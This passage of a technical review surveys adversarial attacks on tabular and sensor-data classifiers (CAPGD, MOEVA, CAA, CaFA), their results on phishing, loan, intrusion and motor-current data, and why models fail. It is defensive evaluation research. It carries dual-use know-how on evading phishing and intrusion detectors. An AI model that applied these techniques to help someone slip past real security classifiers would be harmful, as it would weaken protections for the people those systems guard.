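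CAPGD also adapts its step size, which starts at twice ε so that the attack can explore widely. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if the loss rose in fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint. It also halves the step if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size has not just changed. With the ten steps used in the evaluation, the first checkpoints come after steps 3, 5 and 6. Momentum carries part of the previous movement into the next one:

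z = Π(x^k + η∇L'(x^k))

x^(k+1) = R(Π(x^k + 0.75(z − x^k) + 0.25(x^k − x^(k−1))))

Here η is the current step size and R is the repair. The attack runs once from the original row and once from a random point inside the budget, in case the first run produces only invalid rows. Because the repair comes after the projection, it can push a row back outside the budget. A final check therefore counts a row as adversarial only if it is valid, misclassified and within ε.

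The effect of removing each of these parts varied by table. Without the repair, a TabNet loan model's accuracy under attack rose from 6.3% to 30.4%, but the repair made almost no difference on phishing and intensive-care data. Without the adaptive step size, a TabNet intensive-care model's accuracy under attack rose from 10.2% to 42.3%.

### MOEVA and the combined attack

MOEVA, from the 2021 paper, does without gradients. It is a genetic algorithm, which means that it keeps a population of candidate rows and improves them over many generations. The first generation consists of copies of the original row, because these already satisfy all the rules. In each generation, MOEVA builds new candidates by combining stretches of columns from two parents and then randomly altering some of the features that the attacker can change. It scores each candidate on three objectives, all of which it tries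 to minimise:

- the probability that the model gives to the correct class
- the distance from the original row
- the sum of the penalties for broken rules

MOEVA keeps a candidate if no other candidate is at least as good on all three objectives and better on one, then selects among those to keep them varied. Keeping the objectives separate avoids CPGD's problem of adding conflicting terms together. MOEVA reached a success rate of 97.48% on the loan network, compared with 9.85% for CPGD, and it also works on random forests, which have no gradient. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* calls it the state of the art among search attacks on constrained tables. Its drawback is that it queries the model about 10,000 times for each row when run for 100 generations of 100 new candidates.

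The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD on every row, then runs MOEVA only on the rows for which CAPGD found no adversarial example. On a TabTransformer phishing detector, CAA took 17 seconds, while MOEVA alone took 75. CAA also lowered accuracy further, to 8.9% compared with 18.2% for MOEVA, because each component finds adversarial rows that the other misses.

### What CAA did to five architectures

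Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on four datasets. The phishing data describe web addresses with 63 features and 14 relations between them. The loan data have only ten relations, but seven are non-linear. The intensive-care data, used to predict whether a patient will survive, have 186 features and 30 linear relations. The fourth dataset contains botnet traffic.

Besides TabTransformer and TabNet, the researchers attacked three other networks. RLN learns how strongly to regularise its weights, which leaves few of them active. STG learns gates that switch features on or off. VIME first trains on unlabelled rows by restoring hidden values. The table gives the accuracy of networks with ordinary training, in percent, before and after CAA. The figures cover only the class where mistakes matter most: phishing addresses, bad loans and patients who died.

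| Architecture | Phishing | Loans | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6 → 8.9 | 69.5 → 7.9 | 75.5 → 45.9 |
| RLN | 94.4 → 10.8 | 68.3 → 0.0 | 77.5 → 60.9 |
| VIME | 92.5 → 49.5 | 67.0 → 2.4 | 72.3 → 50.3 |
| STG | 93.3 → 58.0 | 66.4 → 53.6 | 77.6 → 63.8 |
| TabNet | 93.4 → 11.0 | 67.4 → 0.4 | 79.7 → 5.3 |

Clean accuracy hardly predicts accuracy under attack. The five phishing detectors are within two points of one another on unmodified rows but almost 50 points apart under attack. STG did best on all three datasets, perhaps because its gates leave the attacker fewer useful features. TabNet lost more than 65 points on each. But part of STG's advantage depends on the perturbation budget, ε. When ε rose from 0.5 to 1.0, STG's phishing accuracy under attack fell from 58.0% to 16.1%, about the same as VIME's.

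By the paper's count, CAA was the strongest attack in 17 of the 20 settings, and it lowered accuracy by as much as 96.1 points, for a TabNet botnet detector. That count includes three ties with MOEVA on the botnet data, so CAA beat every other attack in 14 settings. In one loan setting, a graph search called BF* left STG's accuracy 0.6 points lower than CAA did. CAA is therefore a good default, but it is not guaranteed to find the worst case.

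### Learning the rules from the data

CAA needs hand-written rules, whereas CaFA, the attack system of Ben-Tov and colleagues, learns relations from the training rows. It expresses them as denial constraints, each of which forbids a combination of comparisons between two rows. In a bank's marketing data, for example, one row might be a real client with zero earlier calls and the outcome of those calls recorded as "unknown". A denial constraint could then forbid any changed row that also has zero earlier calls but a different outcome. CaFA accepts a rule even if up to 1% of the training data breaks it, so that one malformed record cannot eliminate a useful rule.

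Learned rules can reject genuine rows and accept impossible ones. On the bank data, 11.7% of genuine test rows broke at least one of the rules that CaFA kept, and the rules missed 24.9% of the rows that the researchers had deliberately made invalid.

The attack has two stages. TabPGD, a version of PGD for tables, scales its steps to each column's range, rounds whole-number features and changes each categorical feature only as a whole. A solver then changes as few further features as possible to make the row satisfy the learned rules.

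CaFA limits the attacker's cost by bounding the size of each numerical change, as described earlier, and by reducing the number of features that change. After each run of TabPGD, it scores feature i by

pᵢ = gᵢδᵢ / Rᵢ

where gᵢ is the loss gradient, δᵢ the change and Rᵢ the feature's range. It freezes the feature with the lowest score and runs the attack again. This cut the number of changed features by up to half, and successful valid rows differed from the originals in 15 to 30% of their features on average.

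On phishing, bank and income data, CaFA found valid adversarial rows for MLPs more often than PGD, CPGD or MOEVA. The comparison did not include CAPGD or CAA, so it is unclear which of the newer systems is stronger. The researchers also tried to rework 11 real phishing pages by hand, and up to about 55% of them then evaded the detector. In this test, the learned rules gave no improvement over simply changing few features, because they had missed subtle dependencies between the proportions of different kinds of link. Flow records contain many totals and ratios with similar dependencies, so for them it seems wise to write the known formulas by hand and use learned rules only as a supplement.

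### Do constraints protect the model?

Adding a constraint either shrinks the set Δ(x) or leaves it unchanged, so it can never help an attacker. Researchers disagree about how much constraints hinder attacks.

Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that constraints make models considerably more robust. They used phishing data and NSL-KDD, an old intrusion dataset, each reduced to about ten features. To learn the constraints, they started with all possible rules of a certain form and deleted every rule that a real row broke. Up to 82% of PGD's adversarial rows broke the remaining rules. When a solver moved the rows back to valid values, the model regained up to 34% of its accuracy. CPGD's low success rate on the loan data is consistent with their conclusion.

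Later papers attribute the earlier results to weaknesses in the attacks. Simonetto and colleagues attribute CPGD's poor results to its fixed step-size schedule, failure to adapt to progress, lack of validity checks between steps and single starting point. On the same loan data and under the same rules, their RLN model's accuracy stayed at 68.3% against CPGD but fell to 0.2% against CAPGD. Ben-Tov and colleagues responded directly to Sheatsley and colleagues by attacking a phishing detector under rules learned by the same method. CaFA produced valid adversarial rows for 87.6% of the samples, compared with at most 60% in the earlier study. Plain PGD reached 67.1% after tuning. The earlier study also counted every row that the solver could not repair as correctly classified, which raised the measured robustness.

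The two versions of the CAA work report conflicting results for CPGD, which strengthens the suspicion that implementation matters a great deal. In the 2023 version, CPGD reduced an RLN loan model's accuracy to 1.9%. In the 2024 paper, it had no effect, with the same budget and almost the same clean accuracy. This may be because the 2023 version rescales the gradient to a fixed length before each step, while the formula in the 2024 paper uses the raw gradient, which can make the steps tiny. A low success rate for a constrained gradient attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness until a second attack gives a similar result.

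Constraints do have some effect, though. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues added features to the loan data, each recording whether exactly one of two existing features was at or above its average. The attacker had to keep these consistent with the existing features. The success rate of CPGD, a gradient attack, fell from 9.85% to zero, but that of MOEVA, a search attack, fell only from 97.48% to 80.43%.

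Constraints can also stop an attacker who does not know them. In the 2023 experiments, attackers who worked from a substitute model and ignored the constraints failed completely. Defenders can't rely on this, because anyone familiar with the data knows that a mean cannot exceed a maximum, and CaFA can learn many other constraints from a sample of rows. On balance, the evidence favours the later papers. Constraints make the attacker's search harder, but most of the neural networks tested on the phishing and loan data were still badly exposed.

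### White-box, transfer or query attack

A defender who owns the model already has white-box access, so CAPGD is a sensible first attack. It should not be the only one, because a black-box attack that queries the model can succeed where misleading gradients cause CAPGD to fail. CAA is useful partly because it includes both kinds of attack.

Query attacks differ in how much of the model's output they need. MOEVA uses the model's probabilities. Decision-based attacks such as HopSkipJump use only the predicted class, which is closer to what an intruder sees when a connection goes through or gets blocked. *Boundary on the Table (2025)* proposes a decision-based attack for tabular data and notes that HopSkipJump needs careful adaptation to handle categorical features.

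Any such result should include the number of queries. When Simonetto and colleagues raised MOEVA's search from 2,500 to 40,000 queries per row, the accuracy of an RLN phishing detector fell from 61.2% to 13.4%. An operator who blocks a client after a few hundred suspicious requests faces a much weaker attack than either of these.

Transfer attacks estimate what an outsider could do without querying the target. In the same experiments, phishing and loan models with ordinary training were vulnerable to them even when the attacker had only similar data and none of the target's training rows. Transfer attacks can also be used when the target has no usable gradient. A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the substitute model may have learned a different decision boundary.

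### Signs of a failed attack

The clearest sign of a weak attack is a success rate that falls as ε grows. Every change allowed at ε = 1 is also allowed at ε = 5, so the best attack at the larger budget cannot do worse. Yet under CAA, the accuracy of the TabTransformer loan model was 7.9% at ε = 0.5, 2.2% at ε = 1 and 7.1% at ε = 5. For STG on the same data, accuracy rose from 38.5% at ε = 1 to 48.9% at ε = 5. Accuracy rose because the attack searched the larger space less effectively, not because the models became more robust. This may be because CAPGD's first step is twice ε and can move the row far from any valid solution. The remedy is to carry successful rows over from smaller budgets to larger ones.

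Giving an attack more computation should not raise the model's accuracy. In the 2023 experiments, however, quadrupling MOEVA's queries on the RLN loan model raised its accuracy under attack from 0.6% to 7.6%. The attack would not weaken in this way if it kept the best valid row from every generation.

Another warning sign is an attack with less access to the model reducing accuracy more than one with full access. On the TabTransformer loan model, MOEVA reduced accuracy to 10.7% without using gradients, while CAPGD, with full access to the weights, reduced it only to 27.1%. Accuracy that does not change under attack is also suspicious. CPGD left all five loan models in the 2024 paper exactly at their clean accuracy, but CAPGD reduced three of them to below 7%.

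Reporting validity and misclassification separately helps show why an attack failed. If an attack fools the model but breaks the rules, as PGD did on the loan data, the constraint handling needs work. If the rows are valid but the model classifies them correctly, the search may be too weak, or the model may be robust. It also helps to report the size of the violations. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories (2025)* measures this as a sum of squares, and reports that its method fools a loan model as effectively as earlier attacks with far smaller violations. But this total can be small even when every row breaks a rule, so it cannot replace the share of adversarial rows that are fully valid.

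## How far accuracy falls on sensor-derived data

In the worst published cases, small changes to sensor-derived data have reduced a network's accuracy from above 90% to below 5%. Studies differ in their perturbation budgets, data scaling and models, and some do not report accuracy.

Two of the studies cover many datasets. TabAttackBench, by He and colleagues, covers eleven, and *Holistic Deep Learning* (Bertsimas, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2021) reports attacks on one MLP design across 45 datasets from the public UCI repository. Nassiri and colleagues attacked classifiers of network traffic. Two older studies used other kinds of model. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports attacks on boosted trees, including one trained on motor currents. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Systems for User Identification based on Motion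 Sensors* (Benegui and Ionescu, 2020) reports attacks on convolutional networks that recognise a phone's user.

| Source | Data | Model | Scaling | Attack and budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Neutrino detector (MiniBooNE) | FT-Transformer | min-max | iterated FGSM, ℓ∞, levels off at 0.1 | accuracy 84% → 0% |
| Bertsimas and colleagues | Robot with 24 ultrasound sensors | MLP | not stated | PGD, ℓ∞, 0.1 | accuracy 92.4% → 3.0% |
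| Bertsimas and colleagues | Sonar echoes | MLP | not stated | PGD, ℓ∞, 0.1 | accuracy 83.3% → 5.7% |
| Bertsimas and colleagues | Simulated gamma-ray telescope | MLP | not stated | PGD, ℓ∞, 0.1 | accuracy 87.1% → 15.1% |
| Nassiri and colleagues | Device traffic (N-BaIoT) | TabPFN-2.5 | standardised | transferred PGD, ℓ∞, 0.30 | evasion rate 54 points above noise |
| Nassiri and colleagues | Network flows (CIC-IDS2017) | TabPFN-2.5 | standardised | transferred PGD, ℓ∞, 0.20 | evasion rate 38 points above noise |
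| Chen and colleagues | Motor currents (Sensorless) | boosted trees | min-max | search for the smallest ℓ∞ change | average change needed 0.023 |
| Benegui and Ionescu | Phone motion signals | four convolutional networks | signals turned into images | four attacks, no fixed budget | error 4–8% → 99.5–100% |

The four accuracy drops in the table range from 72 to 89 percentage points. Judging whether losses this large are particular to sensor data requires running the same test on other kinds of tabular data.

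### Eleven tables in TabAttackBench

He and colleagues trained logistic regression, an MLP, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer on each table, then attacked the 20% of rows held out for testing. Three attacks have an ℓ∞ budget: FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without a random starting point. The other two, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, search for a small ℓ2 change that crosses the decision boundary.

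The benchmark presents its success rates as curves, which include rows that the model misclassified before the attack. An MLP that classifies 75% of white wines correctly therefore starts with a success rate of 25%. He and colleagues also list the ε at which each curve stopped rising, which gives a rough comparison between tables:

| Dataset | Columns | Origin of the values | Clean accuracy, MLP | ε where FGSM levels off (MLP / TabTransformer / FT-Transformer) |
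|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniBooNE | 50 | neutrino detector | 83.7% | 0.1 / 0.07 / 0.1 |
| phoneme | 5 | recorded speech | 78.7% | 0.3 / 1 / 1 |
| White wine | 11 | laboratory chemistry | 74.7% | 0.3 / 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Red wine | 11 | laboratory chemistry | 73.4% | 0.3 / 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Higgs | 28 | simulated particle detector | 72.3% | 0.07 / 0.07 / 0.07 |
| BreastCancer | 30 | microscope images | 97.4% | 0.3 / 0.3 / 0.3 |
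| house_16H | 16 | census of housing | 85.8% | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.1 |
| jm1 | 21 | measures of software code | 81.0% | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Electricity | 7, plus 1 categorical | market prices and demand | 76.4% | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Adult | 6, plus 8 categorical | census of people | 83.4% | 1 / 1 / 0.3 |
| COMPAS | 8, plus 8 categorical | criminal records | 67.4% | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.3 |

The tables of instrument readings include those where FGSM needed the smallest and the largest perturbations to have its full effect. On MiniBooNE, it had to be able to move each column by 7 to 10% of its range. On phoneme, it needed ε = 1 against two of the three networks, which lets the attacker set any column to any value. It needed the least on Higgs. The Higgs columns include energies with long tails, so 7% of a column's range probably covers much of the ordinary variation, as it would for the invented duration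 feature.

The ε at which an attack levels off does not show how far accuracy has fallen. For MiniBooNE, He and colleagues report that BIM reached a 100% success rate against FT-Transformer, which means that accuracy fell from 84% to zero. At the largest budget, ε = 1, the success rate dropped to about 40%, but they restored it by using smaller steps and 20 iterations instead of ten. Testing only at ε = 1 with the default settings would therefore have overstated the network's robustness.

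Models also fail this completely on data that did not come from sensors. On jm1, the success rates of several attacks jumped from their starting rates to nearly 100% once ε passed a certain value. On Electricity, even the Carlini–Wagner attack, which was often the weakest, reached almost 100% success against the MLP and TabTransformer.

Adult and COMPAS were the most robust of the datasets without sensor readings, but most of the attacks barely changed the categorical columns. Against the neural networks, FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner changed 72 to 99% of the numerical features and at most 1% of the categorical ones. Only six of Adult's 105 columns after one-hot encoding are numerical, so these attacks changed only a small part of its input.

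He and colleagues interpret this as a bias of the attacks towards continuous features. The software may explain it better. FGSM moves every column whose gradient is not exactly zero, so it should also have changed occupation or marital status if the network used them. It changed none of the categorical columns, which suggests that no gradient reached them. FGSM and BIM did change 40 to 52% of the categorical columns when the target was logistic regression.

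PGD changed about half of the categorical columns on every model, which He and colleagues attribute to its projection step. But a random start alone would produce the same figure. It moves each 0 or 1 up or down at random, and if the software then clips values to between 0 and 1, it undoes about half of these changes. If this explanation is right, none of the five attacks really tested the neural networks' categorical features, so the apparent robustness of Adult and COMPAS is weak evidence that such tables are safer than sensor data.

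The attacks with an ℓ∞ budget also produced very unusual rows. By the deviation measure, nearly all of their rows on Adult and COMPAS were outliers, compared with 6 to 34% for Carlini–Wagner and 20 to 51% for DeepFool. The ℓ∞ attacks had outlier rates of 98 to 100% on white wine, but the rate on phoneme was as low as 11% for BIM against TabTransformer. On MiniBooNE, even Carlini–Wagner had high rates, from 20 to 79%.

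Outlier rates from different tables are hard to compare because they seem to come from different budgets, so a high rate may reflect the budget more than the table. The benchmark gives ε = 0.3 as the standard for this part. Phoneme has five columns, so that budget allows an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.67, but the reported distance for PGD against logistic regression is 1.27. That distance is possible at ε = 1, the budget at which the attack levelled off. Several other distances also exceed what 0.3 allows and fit the budgets at which those attacks levelled off.

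### Network traffic and the share of damage due to noise

Classifiers of network traffic start from higher accuracy. The three models that Nassiri and colleagues tested classified at least 99.5% of unmodified rows correctly on both datasets. The researchers gave each model 2,000 labelled rows, had it classify 1,000 others, and repeated this five times with different samples. They had already removed duplicate rows, which made up 41% of N-BaIoT, and a few columns that alone were almost enough to classify the rows correctly.

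The attacker in this experiment could see the target's probabilities but not its weights. The substitute network agreed with its target on 98 to 99% of clean rows, which Nassiri and colleagues take to mean it was a good match. This check is weak here, because any two classifiers that are both 99% accurate must agree on at least 98% of rows. They can still have different decision boundaries, so an attacker with the weights might lower accuracy further.

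The table shows the gap, which is the evasion rate minus the rate for random noise of the same maximum size, in percentage points:

| Model | CIC-IDS2017 | N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | largest gap 38.0, at ε = 0.20 | largest gap 54.3, at ε = 0.30 |
| TabICL | 35.1 at ε = 0.05, 0.6 at ε = 0.50 | 0.1 at ε = 0.05, 51.4 at ε = 0.50 |
| XGBoost | largest gap 38.5, at ε = 0.30 | largest gap 52.0, at ε = 0.10 |

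XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees, was about as vulnerable to attack as TabPFN-2.5, so whatever makes these datasets easy to attack is not specific to neural networks.

Some of the results look less serious when compared with the random-noise control. At ε = 0.50 on N-BaIoT, the attack changed 64.7% of XGBoost's correct predictions, which would leave its accuracy at about 35%. Random noise alone changed 26.1%, so about two-fifths of the damage did not require carefully chosen changes to the data.

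A high noise rate may worry someone who runs physical sensors more than a large gap, since electrical noise and drift happen without an attacker. But the control may overstate the effect of ordinary noise, because it moved every column independently by up to half a standard deviation. A real disturbance to a signal would move the columns computed from it together.

These rates are also not estimates of how often an intruder would succeed. The evasion rate covers all correctly classified rows, so it can include benign flows that the attack turns into false alarms. The attack could also change every column freely, so the rows it produces may not match any traffic that someone could send.

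### Motor currents, phones and wearables

The Sensorless dataset has 48 columns computed from the currents of an electric motor, and 11 classes for the motor's condition. Chen and colleagues trained XGBoost on it with every column scaled from 0 to 1, and the model's clean accuracy was 99.7%. For each of 5,000 rows, they looked for the smallest ℓ∞ change that would fool the model, using an attack that needs only the predicted class. The attack needed an average change of 0.023, or 2.3% of each column's range. On Covertype, which describes patches of forest by features such as elevation and soil type, the average was 0.061 and clean accuracy was 87.7%.

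The true minimum distance is probably smaller. An exact solver was also feasible on five other datasets, where it found average distances 7 to 62% shorter than the search did.

Chen and colleagues also trained more robust versions of these models, with ε = 0.05 for Sensorless and ε = 0.2 for Covertype. ε is a training setting, the change in each value that the method prepares the model for, so the two settings don't measure how fragile each dataset is. After this training, the average distance rose from 0.023 to 0.035 on Sensorless and from 0.061 to 0.081 on Covertype.

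Studies of phones and wearables often give the model the signal itself. This is time-series data rather than tabular data, because the inputs are successive readings of the same quantity and their order matters. Benegui and Ionescu used 1.5-second recordings of 50 people tapping a phone's screen. Each recording had three accelerometer signals and three gyroscope signals, of about 150 readings each. They arranged the signals as a grey-scale image and trained four convolutional networks to identify the user.

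The networks misidentified 4.45 to 8.25% of the original recordings. All four attacks raised the error of the network they targeted to between 99.5 and 100%. However, the attacks had no fixed limit on how much they could change a recording, and some enlarged the change until the network failed. An error near 100% therefore shows that adversarial examples exist for nearly every recording, which is a much weaker finding than the same error with changes limited to a small ε.

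Converting the signals to images repeats each signal several times within an image. The attacks apparently altered the image directly, and nothing required them to change every copy of a reading in the same way, so some of the altered images may not correspond to any recording.

On networks that the attacks had not targeted, the error rate for altered images depended heavily on the attack. DeepFool's images gave error rates of 5.25 to 9.30%, about the same as the original recordings. Images from the saliency map attack, which mainly changes the inputs that most affect the output, gave error rates of 30.8 to 93.2%. A weighted vote of all four networks had an error rate of 2.45% on the originals and 86.75% on the worst set of altered images.

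*Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2020) tested whether attacks built on one activity-recognition model also fool another, including across people, body positions and datasets. Attacks meant only to cause an error transferred well in most cases. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong activity, success ranged from 0 to 80%. Transfer weakened sharply as the source and target data became less alike, so an attacker with wrist-sensor data may have trouble fooling a model built for a chest strap.

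### Sensor tables next to other tables

Judging whether these losses are unusually large requires comparing them with losses on other tables at the same budget, scaling, model and clean accuracy. Results from Bertsimas and colleagues allow a close approximation, though their study was not designed for this comparison. They used an MLP with two hidden layers of 128 units on all 45 tables and attacked it with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Each accuracy is an average over ten networks, trained on different splits of the data and tested on the same held-out rows.

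Their results include sensor tables and other tables with almost the same clean accuracy:

| Sensor table | Accuracy before → after | Other table | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 24 ultrasound sensors | 92.4% → 3.0% | Spam, word frequencies in email | 92.7% → 40.7% |
| Ozone, weather measurements | 93.7% → 49.6% | Business descriptions, word counts | 93.7% → 0.0% |
| Ionosphere, radar returns | 94.9% → 19.4% | Balance scale, weights and distances | 94.2% → 17.4% |
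| Robot, 4 distances | 97.8% → 3.4% | Settings of a climate simulation | 97.8% → 0.0% |

Accuracy drops by an average of 76 points on the sensor tables and 80 points on the others. Four pairs are too few to show that sensor data are safer, and a different selection would change the averages. But near-total loss of accuracy also occurs on data that don't come from sensors. It doesn't require dozens of overlapping columns either, since accuracy fell from 97.9% to 5.3% on a version of the robot data with only two columns.

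Ozone days are rare, and a program that never predicted one would apparently score about 94.5%, slightly more than the network did on clean data. The 49.6% accuracy that remains under attack may therefore reflect how common the other class is more than any resistance in the weather measurements. On the word-count data, PGD could add a fraction of a word in each of 856 columns, so an attack limited to whole counts might do less damage.

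The perturbation budget, ε, may also have been too large to distinguish the tables' robustness well. Bertsimas and colleagues trained other networks to resist perturbations, and on the robot data most of these had a robust accuracy of exactly 39.69%, whether the table had 24, four or two columns. The most likely explanation is that they gave every row the most common label. If so, even training for robustness did not produce useful classifiers at this budget, and a smaller ε would give a more informative ranking.

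The paper describes the data splits, the network and the tuning, but not how the columns were scaled, so a budget of 0.1 could be a tenth of a column's range or a tenth of its standard deviation. The researchers tuned the networks separately for clean and robust accuracy, so the two figures for a table may come from different networks. This probably matters little for the ordinary MLP, because its tuning only chose between two learning rates.

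TabAttackBench fills the gap on scaling because it min-max scales all its numerical columns. Among its MLPs, MiniBooNE and house_16H have similar clean accuracy, and FGSM levelled off at a budget of 0.1 on both. White wine and Electricity are also close in clean accuracy, but the attack needed 0.3 to level off on white wine and only 0.1 on Electricity. It likewise needed 0.3 on phoneme and 0.1 on jm1. In these pairs, the attack never levelled off at a smaller budget on the instrument table (MiniBooNE, white wine or phoneme) than on the other table. This comparison is limited to the levelling-off budget because the benchmark does not tabulate the accuracy that remained after the attack.

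Chen and colleagues also tested boosted trees on webspam, a table of text features from web pages. The webspam model had 99.2% clean accuracy, compared with 99.7% for the model trained on the Sensorless motor-current data. The average change needed to fool each model was almost the same, at 0.024 for webspam and 0.023 for Sensorless. Both tests used the same scaling and attack, although the webspam model had more and deeper trees.

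None of these comparisons both reports accuracy under attack and matches budget, scaling, model and clean accuracy. Across them, however, sensor tables lose a lot of accuracy, and other numerical tables often lose just as much. There is therefore little evidence that sensor data are more fragile than other numerical data. It remains unclear whether they are more fragile than mostly categorical data, because the attacks in TabAttackBench hardly tested the categorical columns.

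## Finding the cause of a large drop

A network may classify 98% of motor records correctly, but only 30% after an attack. The attacker may have benefited from the number of columns, from columns that normally move together, or from classes that lie close to each other. The network may depend on one suspicious column or react badly to any disturbance. The attack budget may also be so large that some of the changed records really belong to the other class. These causes need different remedies, and several can affect the same network. Most experiments on them used images, so a mechanism demonstrated there may be only plausible for a sensor table.

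### Many columns that can move at once

For any linear score s = w·x + b, as in the FGSM example, the largest shift within an ℓ∞ budget is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

With 100 features of weight 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the score shifts by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. A record with a score of 0.4 ends at −0.1 and changes class, although each column contributes only 0.005. The smallest budget that changes this record's class is its score divided by the sum of the weights, 0.4/5 = 0.08.

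Random noise changes the score far less because its effects mostly cancel. If each feature moves by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the score shifts with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Reversing a score of 0.4 would take a shift of 14 standard deviations.

The derivation is exact for linear models. The number of columns can help to explain why a sensor table fails, but not why it would fail more easily than an image, because images have far more inputs. A small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset has 3,072 values, while the Sensorless motor table has 48 columns. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that in many newly initialised networks the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which plays the role of ‖w‖₁, grows with the square root of the number of inputs. By that rule, the gradient norm would be eight times as large for the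 photograph, which has 64 times as many inputs.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute that extra inputs make a model more fragile. They enlarged images of handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel for both. The new pixels repeated what the old ones showed, so the classifier's score on unaltered images grew as fast as the change an attacker could make to it. The same should happen when software computes ten more averages from the same stretch of signal.

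Results for boosted trees also show no simple link between robustness and the number of columns. Chen and colleagues needed an average ℓ∞ change of 0.014 to fool a model on HIGGS, a particle-physics table with 28 columns, but 0.072 on handwritten digits with 784 pixels. On cod-rna, a table with eight columns, the average was 0.053.

Researchers disagree about whether the linear argument holds for deep networks. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports controlled experiments that support it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where a network's behaviour changes along a line through the input space, and found significantly more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in random directions. Replacing w with the gradient of the network's score gives the sum ε‖∇s‖₁, which is therefore only an estimate of how far an attacker can move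 the score.

Accuracy does not always collapse on purely numerical tables either. *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution* (2025) describes a network that reached 0.88 clean accuracy and about 0.72 adversarial accuracy on particle-physics data. The competition used its own test, so the 16-point drop is not comparable with the PGD results above.

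To test this explanation, the experimenter can let the attack change only k randomly chosen columns and increase k. In the linear example, each column adds 0.005 to the shift, so the attack needs more than 80 of the 100 columns to reverse the score. A gradual rise in damage as k increases supports the explanation. If the damage jumps whenever the attack can change one specific column, the number of columns is not the main cause.

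### Correlated readings

Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.99, like two sensors on the same motor bearing. Their difference has a variance of

1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02

and so a standard deviation of 0.14. An attacker who raises one reading by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.2 takes a step of √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28 in ordinary distance. But the difference between the sensors changes by 0.4, which is 2.8 of its standard deviations. If the attacker raises both by 0.2, the ordinary distance is the same, but the average of the two sensors moves by only 0.2 standard deviations.

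A model that relies on the difference between the sensors is therefore vulnerable to this attack. Suppose it reports a fault when the first sensor reads more than 0.3 above the second. If a faulty motor has a difference of 0.5, the attack reduces it to 0.1 by moving each reading by only a fifth of its standard deviation, and the model classifies the motor as healthy. This need not be a training error, since the difference may be what indicates the fault. In that case, a model that ignored it would be more robust but less useful.

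A model can also rely unnecessarily on a direction in which the data hardly vary, which Tanay and Griffin call boundary tilting. The training records barely constrain the angle of the decision boundary in that direction, so the boundary can tilt until it lies very close to the data. In their example, the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in another, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the narrow direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of records.

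That example requires almost perfect copies. By the same formula, two features with a correlation of 0.99 have a variance ratio of about 0.005, and the same tilt would change 13% of classifications, which would normally show up during training. A tilt that changes few classifications is more likely in tables that list nearly the same quantity twice, such as a flow table with both an average segment size and a mean packet length for the same direction.

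Experiments with deep networks fit this mechanism. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) found that adversarial perturbations generally do not follow the directions in which the training data vary most. In *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (2018), correlations within PGD perturbations faded with distance much faster than correlations within the images themselves. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

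*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) compared three ways to distribute training perturbations among directions. Concentrating them in the directions where the data vary least worked well, as the mechanism predicts. Distributing them uniformly also worked well, so the result does not isolate low-variance directions as the cause. The mechanism is plausible for sensor tables and holds exactly in the two-sensor example, but this evidence does not demonstrate it on real readings.

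Two kinds of random noise can test whether the model depends on relations between columns. Independent noise of up to 0.2 on each sensor would change the faulty record's classification to "healthy" about one time in eight. Noise of the same size that follows the sensors' correlation would almost never do so, because it moves both readings together. A large gap between the two results suggests that the model does depend on these relations. The experimenter can also retrain with a stronger penalty on large weights. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers, too little regularisation let the boundary tilt and overfit. If a stronger penalty reduces the drop without lowering clean accuracy, unnecessary tilting was probably part of the cause.

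### Narrow margins and skewed features

Some records may simply lie close to records of another class. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data r-separated if any two records of different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that a classifier then exists that is right on every record and stays right after any change smaller than r. For two classes it uses the sign of

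f(x) = (distance to the negative class − distance to the positive class) / 2r

If records of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a change smaller than r cannot bring a record closer to the wrong class than to its own. But if two records of different classes are less than 2ε apart, an attacker who can move each record by up to ε can move both to the same point, and no classifier can then label both correctly.

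The classes in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist. The closest pair of training images from different classes has an ℓ∞ distance of 0.212, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. Ordinary networks still fail on these images under attack, so wide separation does not guarantee that training will produce a robust classifier.

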